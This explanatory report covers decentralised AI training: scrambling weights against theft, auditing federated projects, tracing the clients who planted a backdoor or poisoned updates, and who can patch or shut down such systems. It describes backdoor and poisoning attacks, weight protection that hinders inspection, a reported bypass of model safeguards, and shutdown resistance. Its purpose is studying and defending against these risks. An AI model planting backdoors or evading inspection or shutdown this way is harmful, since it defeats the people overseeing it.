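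Stealing Pluralis-8B would therefore have been much like stealing a model with one guarded copy. Breaking into the company could have been enough, while breaking into hundreds of contributors' machines would not.

Without the checkpoints, if every machine in a stage disappeared, the first replacement would have to start with random weights. The rest of the model is useless if one stage is missing, so a split model needs backups more than an ordinary one does. Anyone who keeps a backup of every stage also has the whole model.

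### Making stolen pieces incompatible

Without a central company, a patient thief could still collect a split model one stage at a time by repeatedly leaving the network and rejoining under new names. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to prevent this. They work at Pluralis, which hopes to charge for access to such models and share the income with the people who trained them. That would be difficult if any contributor could copy the whole model.

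Their method regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages, so that the changes cancel out. Suppose the first stage multiplies a number by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 2. The network picks a random number, multiplies the first stage's weight by it and divides the second stage's weight by it:

| Moment | First stage | Second stage | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
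| Start | × 3 | × 2 | × 6 |
| After a change of 4 | × 12 | × 0.5 | × 6 |
| After a further change of 5 | × 60 | × 0.1 | × 6 |

The complete model multiplies by 6 after every change, but a thief who copies the first stage after the first change (12) and the second stage after the second change (0.1) has a model that multiplies by 1.2. To combine the two stages correctly, the thief needs the number 5, which honest participants discard after use.

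In a real model, the stages hold grids of numbers called matrices. If V is the last matrix in one stage and U is the first in the next, the network replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, where T is a random matrix and T⁻¹ reverses its effect. The product is unchanged, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. For the 1-billion-weight Llama model the researchers used, T has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers, too many for a thief to guess.

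A participant sees the latest T while helping to apply it, and could use it to join pieces taken just before and just after that change. New members therefore wait for two changes before they receive a stage.

Long and colleagues tested whether the repeated changes damage a model. After 10,000 changes, two small language models predicted text almost exactly as well as before, as long as each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights. Without that copy, rounding errors built up and could eventually ruin models stored at low precision. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3% and used about 10% more graphics memory. The method made training take 1.6% longer.

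They then tried to repair a model made of mismatched pieces by training it further. It initially performed about as badly as a model with random weights. Reaching a modest standard of text prediction took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model to the same standard. The stolen pieces would therefore save a thief at most 40% of the computation, making them useful but much less so than a working model.

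A thief can join the pieces more quickly by watching the same input pass through at two different times. In the example, an input of 1 leaves the first stage first as 12 and later as 60, and dividing 60 by 12 gives the missing 5. The same method works with matrices if the thief sees enough repeated inputs. Long and colleagues argue that forcing such repeats is impractical and easy to prevent. A public service would need to prevent them reliably, because its users can send the same prompt as often as they like.

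All these experiments simulated the network on one machine. They did not include real connections between strangers or attacks that infer secrets from details such as timing.

The method probably also makes backups harder. A saved copy of one stage stops working with the neighbouring stages after the next change, just as a stolen copy does. If a stage lost all its machines, the network could not restore it from an old checkpoint without also restoring every other stage from the same moment. Anyone holding that full set of checkpoints would have the complete model, which is what the design is meant to prevent.

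### Colluding holders and copied answers

Pieces taken at the same moment always fit together, so a group with one machine in every stage can assemble the full model, however often the network changes the weights.

Suppose a model has seven stages, and the network assigns machines to them at random. Seven colluding machines would cover all seven stages only about 0.6% of the time, but 20 would do so about 70% of the time. These odds are the same whether there are a hundred other participants or a hundred thousand, so an honest majority does not by itself protect the weights.

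More stages would help, because 20 machines could not cover 50 stages at once. Long and colleagues also suggest limiting each participant to one stage. That rule works only if the network can detect that 20 machines belong to the same person, which is difficult when anyone can join under several names. Stricter identity checks would protect the weights better but make the network less open.

Customers can also copy a split model through its answers, as they can with a guarded one. The changes to the weights don't affect the answers, so they don't protect against distillation. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial language models with a limited number of queries. Long and colleagues cite this work but consider only thieves who take part in the network. An operator can limit how many questions each customer asks, but someone has to be in charge of setting and enforcing the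 limit.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which protects a model's weights from theft, also prevents people from inspecting or disabling them, and that it could help someone host a harmful service without fear of forensic analysis. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results. Because this group could not examine the weights for a hidden backdoor, it would have to rely on testing the model's answers.

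## Auditing a system that no one sees whole

Suppose a model that 20 hospitals trained together starts missing one type of tumour. An investigator would want to know which data went into the model, which code ran, what each hospital contributed and which version of the weights resulted. A company that had trained the model alone could look all of this up in its own records. In a decentralised project, the records are spread among the participants, and some may never have been created.

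| Question | Federated, updates kept | Federated, secure aggregation | Peer-to-peer | Open training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Each owner has its own records | Each owner has its own records | Each owner has its own records | The organiser has the text it assigned, not what contributors used |
| Which code? | The server's code, and the clients' only with attestation | The server's code, and the clients' only with attestation | Each participant has its own records | Contributors may change their methods |
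| Who contributed what? | The server has every update | The server has only totals | Neighbours have the models they received, if they kept them | Updates are visible, but one person may hold several identities |
| Which model resulted? | The server's final version | The server's final version | Each participant has a slightly different one | The organiser's saved version |

### A log that reveals later changes

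Many auditing schemes rely on a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash-linked log, each fingerprint depends on its own entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an early entry therefore alters every fingerprint from that point on.

As a toy version, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits. Three hospitals report how many records they trained on:

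| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes A's 12 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A: 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Hospital B: 30 | 12 × 7 + 30 = 114 | 14 | 21 |
| Hospital C: 25 | 14 × 7 + 25 = 123 | 23 | 72 |

An auditor who wrote down the final fingerprint, 23, at the time would notice that it is now 72. The toy rule is easy to defeat, because also changing B's entry to 23 would restore the second fingerprint to 14. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which make such substitutions impractical.

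The check works only if someone other than the log's keeper has a copy of the last fingerprint. Otherwise the keeper could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The keeper could also show different logs to different auditors, who would discover this only by comparing fingerprints. A blockchain makes both tricks harder because many computers hold copies.

However, the log does not show that an entry was true when someone made it. If Hospital A trained on 10 records and reported 12, the fingerprints still match. They also match if Hospital D trained on 50 records and nobody logged it.

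*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a federated system whose public log contains some entries that outsiders can check and others that they must take on trust. Clients take part anonymously and split each update between two servers, which jointly check its size without either one seeing the update. If a client submits twice in a round, both submissions carry the same temporary pseudonym, so anyone can confirm the duplicate. If the servers reject an update as too large, outsiders can use the log to check that both servers signed the rejection, but they cannot repeat the private size check. Two colluding servers could therefore falsely accuse an honest client, though *VeilFL* assumes that the servers do not collude.

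### What AuditFL records

Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, use a blockchain to keep records of a federated project that anyone can join. A coordinator still combines the updates, but a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, handles the deposits and rewards. The process has five steps:

1. The coordinator publishes the rules and the fingerprint of the starting model, and pays into a reward pool.
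2. Each client reserves a place in the round with a deposit, trains the model, stores its update outside the blockchain and records the update's fingerprint.
3. After the deadline, the coordinator collects the updates, scores them and averages the acceptable ones.
4. The coordinator records the new model's fingerprint, which updates it used and their scores.
5. The contract credits the rewards and refunds, which clients then claim.

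The contract checks that clients had registered the listed updates for that round, then shares out the reward pool R:

reward for update j = R × sⱼ^γ / Σ sᵤ^γ, summed over the updates used,

where sⱼ is the update's score and γ, between 1 and 2, sets how strongly rewards favour high scores. If the pool is 100 and two updates score 3 and 1, the rewards are 75 and 25 when γ is 1, or 90 and 10 when γ is 2. If the coordinator swaps the two scores to favour a friend, the contract pays the friend the larger reward without any objection. It settles the arithmetic but cannot judge the scores.

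An auditor can go further by downloading the stored updates, checking their fingerprints, repeating the averaging and comparing the result with the recorded model. If the test data is public, the auditor can also recalculate the scores. These checks require someone to keep every update in readable form, which exposes the clients to the reconstruction attacks described earlier. Balla and Lalis describe secure aggregation as a compatible option, but it would hide the individual updates, so an auditor could not rescore them.

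A coordinator could also ignore an update and claim that the file was unavailable. The log would show that the client registered the update and that the coordinator did not use it, but not whether the file was available at the time.

Balla and Lalis tested the system on handwritten digits with up to 200 clients and 12 rounds. The largest run used 5,026 transactions and 829.7 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. Clients' reservations and fingerprints accounted for about 87% of the gas. A round with N clients takes 2N + 2 transactions, so a round with 6,500 phones, the minimum for Google's keyboard models, would take about 13,000. Storage on the blockchain was less of a problem, because the fingerprints took up only 0.16 megabytes, compared with 145 megabytes for the files themselves.

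The model was exactly as accurate as one trained with ordinary federated learning, which is expected because both average the same updates. In a separate simulation with 50 clients, training rounds still finished when half the contributions failed. These tests ran on local machines, so they did not measure the delays of a public blockchain. None included a dishonest coordinator or an auditor trying to catch one.

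A server could instead prove that it followed the rules. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the server applied the published rule to the complete set of authenticated updates. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any update, though the server has access to them all. The proof also hides which clients' updates the rule selected, so it can show that the averaging was correct but does not help identify who corrupted the model.

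### Permission before a computation runs

A log helps an investigator after something has gone wrong. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, propose checking requests before anyone uses the data. In their simplest example, a hospital will let a researcher download a dataset in return for a fee and signatures from certain staff:

1. The hospital writes these conditions as a policy that a computer can apply.
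2. The researcher collects the signatures and a payment receipt.
3. A program called the policy engine checks this evidence and issues a capability package, which permits one named user to carry out one operation.
4. A separate program that guards the dataset checks the package and allows only that operation.

The guard program does not need to contain the conditions, so the hospital can change them without reinstalling it. The hospital can also require protected hardware, in which case the package names an attested machine instead of the researcher, and the data can go only to that machine. Without this requirement, the hospital controls the download but not what the researcher does afterwards.

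In a federated project, the data stays at the hospital and the package permits a computation. The hospital could require federated averaging and refuse to send single gradients, which usually reveal more. In the blueprint's example, the hospital also requires at least one other data owner to take part. That requirement is weak, because with only two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

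The system would automatically check the training method and the number of participants, while a trusted third party reviewed the purpose of the research. The hospital could also demand a simulated membership attack on the trained model and forbid use of the model if the attack succeeded. A model that passes this test may still be unsafe, because a stronger attack can succeed where a simple one fails, as in the soybean experiment.

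If the engine logs each request, an auditor can see who had permission to run which computation on which data. A signature shows that someone approved a request, but they may not have read it. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that if one organisation hosts the engine, its correctness depends entirely on that host. They suggest running the policies in protected hardware and keeping the log on many computers. The blueprint is a design with worked examples and has not been tested as a working system. Several of its authors work for companies that build such tools.

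### Whose signature to trust

Before a site runs someone else's training program on its own records, it has to decide whether the program is safe. Fed-BioMed, medical research software mentioned by Kassem and colleagues, makes each site approve a training job before it runs. Kotevska and colleagues argue that this approach scales poorly because sites repeat one another's work and reach inconsistent conclusions. Twenty sites each reviewing the same 30 programs would carry out 600 reviews. One central reviewer would carry out only 30, but every site would have to wait for that reviewer, whose mistakes would affect them all.

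They prefer a scheme in which publishers and reviewers sign programs and a shared hub distributes each program with its signatures. Each site decides whose signatures to trust. One site might accept any two signatures, while a weapons laboratory might require its own reviewer's signature. With three reviewers per program, the 30 programs would need 90 reviews.

Extra signatures help little if the reviewers share a blind spot, as the volunteers who reviewed Venice's encrypted service did. Kotevska and colleagues add that there are no shared standards for program formats, signatures or the rules a site uses to decide whom to trust. A review for one federation may therefore be useless to another.

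### Finding the client behind a backdoor

Suppose 100 clients have trained an image model together, and a user notices that it labels a photograph of a truck as a bird. The photograph has a small mark in one corner, which suggests a backdoor. An investigator's chances of finding the clients responsible depend heavily on which records the server kept.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, assume that the server saved the model and the clients' updates every few rounds. The investigator can then calculate how far each client pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

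sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇L(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ, summed over the saved rounds in which client i took part,

where x is the marked photograph, y is the label "bird", wₜ is the model in round t, gᵢₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the model becomes less likely to answer "bird".

For a model with two weights, a gradient of (−2, 1) and a step size of 1, a client that sent (0.3, −0.1) gets a score of −(−0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7, so it pushed the model towards "bird". A client that sent (−0.1, 0.2) gets −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4, so it pushed the model away from "bird".

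An honest client with many photographs of birds may also score highly. The investigator therefore scores each client again, using a random image labelled "bird" instead of the marked photograph. The honest client tends to score highly on both images, while an attacker scores highly mainly on the marked one. A clustering program then separates the two groups.

In the main tests, where a fifth of the clients were malicious, the method classified 95–100% of clients correctly. The worst result came from a group of 40 clients, where it missed one of the eight attackers and wrongly flagged one honest client. This accuracy may be good enough to start an investigation, but not to expel a hospital without further evidence.

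The method also needs an example of the misbehaviour, and it does not work when attackers make the model worse at everything. Attackers can hide by attacking less often. When each malicious client attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, the investigator missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues point out that the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time, but that could still be dangerous in a medical model.

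Saving 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took 15.2 gigabytes for a small image model. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, the same archive would take about 210 terabytes. A project could keep far less, since saving only 10 rounds still gave 97% accuracy in one test. Even a small archive puts privacy at risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

*TraceFL* (2023) also uses each client's model, but compares its internal units with those that produced a particular answer. It ranks clients by their contribution to that answer, and identified the responsible client 99% of the time on average, compared with 32% for an earlier technique. However, the ranking always puts one client first, even if the answer was a mistake that no one caused deliberately.

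### When the server has only totals

If the server used secure aggregation for all 100 clients and kept no individual updates, it lacks the data to calculate these scores. The investigator can confirm that the model has a backdoor but cannot tell from the totals who planted it.

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, offer a compromise in which the server sees totals for small, overlapping groups. Imagine nine clients in a grid:

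| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | B | C |
| Row 2 | D | E | F |
| Row 3 | G | H | I |

The server gets one total for each row and each column, and tests the six resulting models. If only row 2 and column 3 fail, the suspect is F. If A and F are both malicious, rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 3 all fail, so C and D also come under suspicion. This method reduces privacy, because each client is now hidden in a group of three instead of nine.

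Xhemrishi and colleagues tested 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. Five malicious clients tried to teach an image model to label horses as deer. The attack worked 38% of the time with no defence, and 5% of the time after the server removed the clients that one version of the method flagged. On skin images from different sources, the same version reduced a similar attack from 39% to 18%, but overall accuracy fell from 60% to 55%. The method had also removed honest clients with unusual data. The server tested the groups in only one round, so an attacker who behaved well in that round could have escaped detection.

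One client's update can also be estimated from larger totals. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) considers a publisher that suspects some clients of training on its documents without permission. The publisher has hidden a pattern in the documents, such as facts about invented people. Testing the shared model can show that someone used the documents, but not who.

The server therefore requests totals for random groups that include a particular client, and for groups one member smaller that exclude it. Subtracting the average total of the smaller groups from that of the larger ones gives a rough estimate of the client's update, because the other clients' contributions tend to cancel out. The publisher then checks whether adding this estimate to the shared model strengthens the hidden pattern. When the test didn't compare the result with the shared model alone, it wrongly flagged more than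 57% of honest clients, because the shared model already contained the pattern.

The method found every offender within five rounds and flagged no honest client. It relies on clients following the protocol, so it may not work against an attacker who manipulates updates. To find offenders, it uses the information that secure aggregation leaks when a server compares totals. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this leak, but the server still sends an outside company an estimate of each client's update.

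| What the server kept | What an investigator can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every client's update | Most clients behind a targeted backdoor | A thief could use the archive to reconstruct training data |
| Totals for overlapping groups | A short list of suspects, if few clients are malicious | Less privacy, and false accusations against unusual clients |
| One total for everyone | A fault in the model, but not its source | The attacker can stay in the project |

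An investigator may also have to connect an anonymous account to a real person. In *VeilFL*, a committee can link a client's confirmed faults without learning who the client is. A separate committee can help to identify the client only after a set number of faults, so one accident does not expose anyone. Preparing a submission took about 2 milliseconds and checking it about 3. But Mishra and colleagues count only duplicates and rejected updates as faults, so a client who plants a backdoor using an update within the size limit would remain anonymous.

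When a model leaks, the investigator must sometimes consider the server's operator as a suspect. *ZK-Trace* (2026) gives each client a slightly different copy of the model, so that a leaked copy can be matched to the client that received it. The server also has every copy, so the match cannot show whether the leak came from the client or the server.

### A central developer with all the records

A company that trained the tumour model alone could trace the fault to individual images. Jia and colleagues tested their method on central training by treating each example as a client. On about 20,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned, it correctly classified 99.2% as clean or poisoned, compared with about 83% for earlier methods, but it still flagged about 150 clean images. In a federated project, an investigator could trace the fault only to a hospital, which would then have to search its own records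 or give the investigator access to them.

But the company may refuse to show its records, or show only the ones that suit it. Balla and Lalis warn that a compromised or biased coordinator can hide updates, manipulate the averaging or publish a result whose inputs nobody else can reconstruct. A central developer has at least as much control over what outsiders see as such a coordinator does.

The company could reduce the problem by giving an outsider fingerprints of its data, code and saved models as it worked. An investigator could then check that any records the company later produced were the originals. The company could still withhold records, and the fingerprints would not show whether it had recorded everything.

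If one hospital refuses to cooperate, an investigator loses only that hospital's records, but a full audit may need all 20 hospitals. If each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its records and sharing them, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. An investigator is therefore more likely to get at least some records from the hospitals than from a single company with the same 95% chance, but much less likely to get all of them.

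## Correcting, governing and stopping a decentralised system

Once the hospital that corrupted a shared tumour model has been found, someone still has to patch the model, exclude the hospital, change the rules that let the error through or, if the model is too dangerous to use, shut it down. In a company, the same managers can usually order all four, but a decentralised design can give these powers to different groups or leave nobody with the power to act.

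### Who can do what

| | Federated project | Permissionless network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | The server's operator for the model, and each member for its own software | Whoever can approve an upgrade, and each participant for their own software | The developer publishes a fix, and each user decides whether to install it |
| Exclude a participant | The server's operator | Whoever selects the updates, until the participant returns under a new name | Nobody, though a hosting company can refuse a customer |
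| Change the rules | The operator, or the members under their contract | Whoever holds the upgrade keys | The developer, for future versions only |
| Shut it down | The operator can end training, but members may keep the model | Whoever runs a part that everyone needs, if there is one | Each user, for their own copy |

A federated project is the easiest of the three to correct. The operator can send a repaired model to every client at the start of the next round and ignore a bad client's updates from then on. But expelling a client doesn't undo its influence on the model. If a dishonest hospital joined in round 20 of 100, the surest repair is to go back to the model saved after round 19 and repeat the other 81 rounds without that hospital. The operator must have kept that model and know which hospital to leave out, but secure aggregation can prevent the operator from identifying it.

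A permissionless network can reject someone's updates, but it has trouble stopping that person from returning under a new identity. Deposits and slowly earned ratings make a new identity less useful to a cheat, though they also make joining harder for honest newcomers. If the software is public, participants who dislike a rule change can copy the code and start a rival network, but they need to persuade enough other people to move their machines.

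### Two shutdowns

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to do this to be sure of complying.

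According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers began to regain access the next day. No government had previously caused the suspension of general access to a model.

Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but it objected to this order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It is hard to judge who was right, because Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and the government did not give details of its concern in its letter. The order to a single company made the model unavailable worldwide within hours, and people with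 no connection to the concern lost access for nearly three weeks. Users running open weights on their own machines, including anyone misusing them, could have carried on working.

Resistance to shutdown therefore hinders both censors and regulators with good reason to intervene. But one organisation may still be able to stop a network with many participants. On 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying Bittensor users' digital wallets at 7:06 pm UTC. The Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed the unusual transfers at 7:26 pm. At 7:41 pm it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). The thief had uploaded a malicious version of a software package that many users relied on, and it sent their private keys to the thief's server.

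The halt came 35 minutes after the theft began and probably limited the losses, which reached about $8 million. It also blocked every honest user's transactions, and the network had still not reopened more than a day later. In 2024 the foundation could stop transactions on the blockchain, but this power did not extend to copies of models that people had already downloaded.

Letting any three of five people order a stop would be a compromise between having a single off switch and having none, provided the five are independent.

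### Finding a system and finding its chips

An authority that wants to stop a system must first detect it, then find someone who can carry out the order. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training could make both steps harder, because its sites are less conspicuous than one large data centre and a peer-to-peer network may have nobody in charge. They note that, in 2025, people building decentralised AI recognised the lack of an off switch as a problem but had no clear solution.

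The main reply is that powerful AI still needs scarce chips. Kryś and colleagues themselves accept much of this argument. New training methods change how developers can use computing power but do not remove the need for it, so export controls on chips remain useful. Advanced chips also need very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half their cost and makes them too expensive for most people.

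Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies owned data centres able to supply a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out computing power already collect data on how much each customer uses. If they shared this data with a government, it could identify a customer who had split a large job among several firms.

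This reply is strongest for frontier models and for services with millions of users. It also covers some open networks, since each participant in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have eight data-centre chips. It is weaker for a model like Pluralis-8B, which people helped to train on consumer graphics cards. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between machines, so the argument that monitoring is easy may weaken as developers use reinforcement learning more.

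Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a model can be if it runs on hardware that nobody tracks. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other models. If decentralised AI stays far behind the frontier and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene. The thousandfold gap in training compute that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 supports that view for now, but a given level of capability becomes available to more people as training gets cheaper.

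### A check on concentrated power

Kryś and colleagues also see a political benefit in systems that are hard to stop. People and countries that depend on a few AI companies could lose economic and political influence, and cheap models under collective ownership would give them an alternative. The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates this concern, because customers outside the United States lost a tool they were using after a decision by a government they could not vote out. *Fable's Return and Fallout* suggests that such decisions give other countries a strong incentive to develop their own models.

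Decentralised training can also strengthen the companies it is meant to challenge. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead because they can quickly adopt any improvement to decentralised training. Google DeepMind's work on Decoupled DiLoCo is an example.

Collective ownership also limits concentrated power only if the owners make decisions collectively. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, the two sides disagreed about whether Bittensor's owners did so.

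### Covenant AI against Bittensor

Bittensor consists of many subnets, separate markets that each pay for a particular kind of AI work. The payments, called emissions, are newly created tokens. Covenant ran three subnets until 9 April 2026, when its founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving. The Block reports four accusations by Dare against Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves. Steeves answered them the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

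| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He had no power to do so, but sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running | Whether the sales were a punishment |
| He removed Covenant's power to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | Whether he had a good reason |
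| He withdrew support for its infrastructure on his own authority | He was not sure what this meant | What happened, if anything |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Their timing and effect |

The first accusation and its answer are partly compatible. On Bittensor, buying or selling a subnet's tokens changes its emissions. Steeves said his sales had this effect and that any other holder's would have too. Although the same rules apply to all token holders, a large investor has more influence and could reduce a project's income by selling, without any administrative power.

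Dare also accused Steeves of deploying changes "without process and without consensus". Steeves did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the three people who sign network upgrades. On the evening of Covenant's announcement, he wrote that Bittensor would adopt a new system of subnet ownership based on locked tokens. That does not prove he could impose the system, because others may still have needed to approve it.

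Bittensor's published rules give some evidence of who formally controlled it. Bittensor (2023) announced in a roadmap that the Opentensor Foundation aimed to "slowly release control of the protocol". As of December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* described a system in which a Triumvirate of foundation employees proposed changes and a Senate of leading delegates had to approve them by a majority.

By mid-2026 the rules had reduced outsiders' formal power. The later version of Bittensor's *Governance* states that the network's software no longer included the Senate's voting function and nobody could vote on the blockchain. The Triumvirate held three foundation keys, which controlled upgrades and other privileged operations. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input as Bittensor Redesigns On-Chain* describes this arrangement as centralising authority and limiting oversight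 by others.

Bittensor's *Release process* sets out how a change, including an urgent security patch, reaches the main network:

1. An automated system builds the new software in a way that outsiders can repeat, so they can check that it matches the public code.
2. The system installs the software on two test networks. Human reviewers must approve the second installation.
3. After further approval by reviewers, the system proposes the upgrade to the main network.
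4. Two of the three Triumvirate members sign the proposal, and the new software replaces the old.

The developers cannot simply reverse a faulty upgrade. They have to send a newer version through the same steps.

Under these rules, no one person can upgrade the network. But nobody can tell from the rules whether the signers decide independently. If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of approving a harmful change under pressure, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7%. If all three follow one person's instructions, the chance is 5%, the same as with a single signer.

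Bittensor's *Governance Plan* would add a second stage of review. After the Triumvirate approved a change, up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners would have a day or two to cancel it. Cancelling would require at least 51% of them (17 of 32) to vote against the change. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically. A group of at most 20 selected members would decide which changes to propose. As of early August 2026, the plan was not in force on the main network.

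Dare's description of Bittensor as centralised is well supported. The rules and the events of 2024 show that a small group could change its software and that the foundation had been able to halt its transactions. But his claims that Steeves directed the signers and set out to punish Covenant remain allegations.

Covenant could still leave without anyone's approval. Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant announcing its departure, so the threat of losing a major project may restrain whoever runs a network. A small project has less leverage, and leaving meant giving up the network's payments. Dare said Covenant would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere.

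### The developer that the law expects

Many AI rules single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. American and European regulators were both using such thresholds when *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure available. Training compute is a number that correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a filter that triggers further duties, such as reporting to the government, testing the model's capabilities and monitoring incidents.

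Clark pointed out in Import AI (2025) that much AI policy assumes very few organisations will train powerful systems, each with a vast amount of compute. A company that trains a model alone knows how much computation it used and can test the result, but in an open network each participant knows only its own share. A regulator might not find anyone who accepts responsibility for the total.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the model is free. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added that when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

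By that definition, the best-known open training runs had fairly clear candidates for provider. Covenant AI and Pluralis organised their runs and put their names on the models. Someone who lent a machine for a few days would probably not be a provider, because they neither ran the project nor released the model. It would be harder to identify the provider of a model that anonymous participants designed, trained and published together without a company or coordinator.

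The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and providers of such models have stricter duties. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Its provider could still have ordinary duties, such as documenting the model, but the amount of compute alone would not trigger the stricter ones.

In October 2026 the EU opened its first inquiry under the Act, according to a headline linked in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026). It concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which regulators can easily identify and contact, so it provides little evidence about how the Act would work for a network with no company in charge.

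The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base frontier AI regulation on the organisation instead of the model. The rules could, for example, cover any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. This would work for a company that trained one model across many of its own sites, because all the spending would still be in its accounts. It would work less well for a volunteer network, where hundreds of participants would each pay for their own machines.

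Naming a responsible party also doesn't give that party the means to act. A developer that publishes its weights is easy to identify but cannot recall them. In a permissionless network, a few people may hold the keys even though the law does not recognise them as the provider. A regulator therefore needs to know who can still change or stop the system, as well as who released it.

### Tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers

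Researchers think dispersed training could weaken rules based on compute thresholds. Most of the remedies they propose concern the hardware and the people who run it. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, examining financial records for unexplained spending, and setting limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes measures that could support an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The institute wants a group of countries led by the United States and China to enforce the agreement. Governments would first locate and track as many existing AI chips as possible. Owners of clusters above a set size would register them and accept monitoring. Inspectors could visit sites at random or when they suspected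 a violation, and researchers who reported secret projects would get rewards and legal protection.

The measures are meant to work together. Tracking leaves fewer chips unaccounted for, and a large secret project would need many technicians, any of whom might report it. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a project could stay hidden. But its analysis relies on a simulation, which cannot show how many people would come forward, and on the assumption that the major powers cooperate. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues warned that two simpler measures, identity checks on cloud customers and monitoring of their workloads, were not advancing fast enough.

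These remedies mainly address secret training. An open network has to recruit strangers in public, so a regulator can find it as easily as a volunteer can. The regulator would still need to identify who has effective control, and chip tracking would not reveal who holds the signing keys. Chip tracking would also do little about a finished model that runs on an ordinary computer.

A register of chips would help inspectors find large clusters, but a hostile state that stole it would have a list of targets. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf give governments good reason to guard such a register closely, and might make some owners reluctant to appear in it.
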